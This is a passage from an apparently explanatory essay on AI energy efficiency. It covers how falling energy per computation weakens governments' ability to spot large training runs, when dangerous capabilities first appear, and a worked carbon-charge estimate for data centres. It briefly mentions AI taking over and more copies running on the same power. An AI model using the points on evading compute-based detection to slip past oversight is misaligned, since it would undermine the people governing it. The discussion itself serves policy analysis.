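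Greater efficiency weakens these controls. At Sharma's 1 trillion FLOP per joule, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 gigawatt-hours, or 1.2 megawatts for 100 days, which is as much power as many factories use. If the rough estimate that energy per result falls fourfold a year also held for training, then five years later training an equally capable model would take only 1.1 kilowatts for 100 days, about as much as a small electric heater uses. Training may not improve that quickly, but Byrnes thinks a gaming computer from 2023 could probably run human-level AI. Governments couldn't find such a system from its electricity use, and inspecting every home computer would require intrusive surveillance.

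*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason for some optimism. Better methods let small developers catch up with today's best models, but they also let the largest developers build stronger ones. Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first in large data centres, which would give governments time to prepare before others could copy them. This is plausible if progress is gradual, but governments could have very little time if, as Cannell suggests, a single discovery about learning made it possible to train brain-sized agents on existing chips.

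Environmental and safety goals therefore conflict to some extent. Keeping AI inefficient on purpose would waste energy, and companies would have a strong incentive to cheat because efficient software also needs fewer chips. It would be more practical for governments to act while dangerous systems still need large sites, by requiring tests, securing the most capable models against theft and strengthening defences against misuse.

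### What measurements can and can't decide

Putting a price on climate damage shows where measurement ends and values begin. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage. The grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a charge equal to the damage would be

366 g/kWh × $190 per tonne ≈ 7 cents per kWh

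A large AI data centre costs about 97 cents for each kilowatt-hour it could use, so the charge would raise its costs by about 7%. Most companies would keep their data centres running but have more reason to buy clean power.

Engineers can check the emissions and accountants can check the costs, but the $190 partly reflects a moral choice about how much future harm should count today, which is set by the discount rate. The agency's estimate was $340 with a lower rate and $120 with a higher one. Across that range, the charge would be between 4 and 12 cents, so the choice of rate affects the conclusion less than one might expect. Who is harmed and who benefits matters more. Someone whose home floods may gain nothing from AI, and that would be unfair even if the total benefits exceeded the total costs.

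Most people's views on building advanced AI also depend on what they expect it to do. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases could reasonably accept a system that used ten times as much power. Someone who expects it to take over has at least as much reason to oppose an efficient system as an inefficient one, since more copies could run on the same power supply. They disagree partly about values and partly about facts, and measuring energy per task more precisely wouldn't settle either disagreement.
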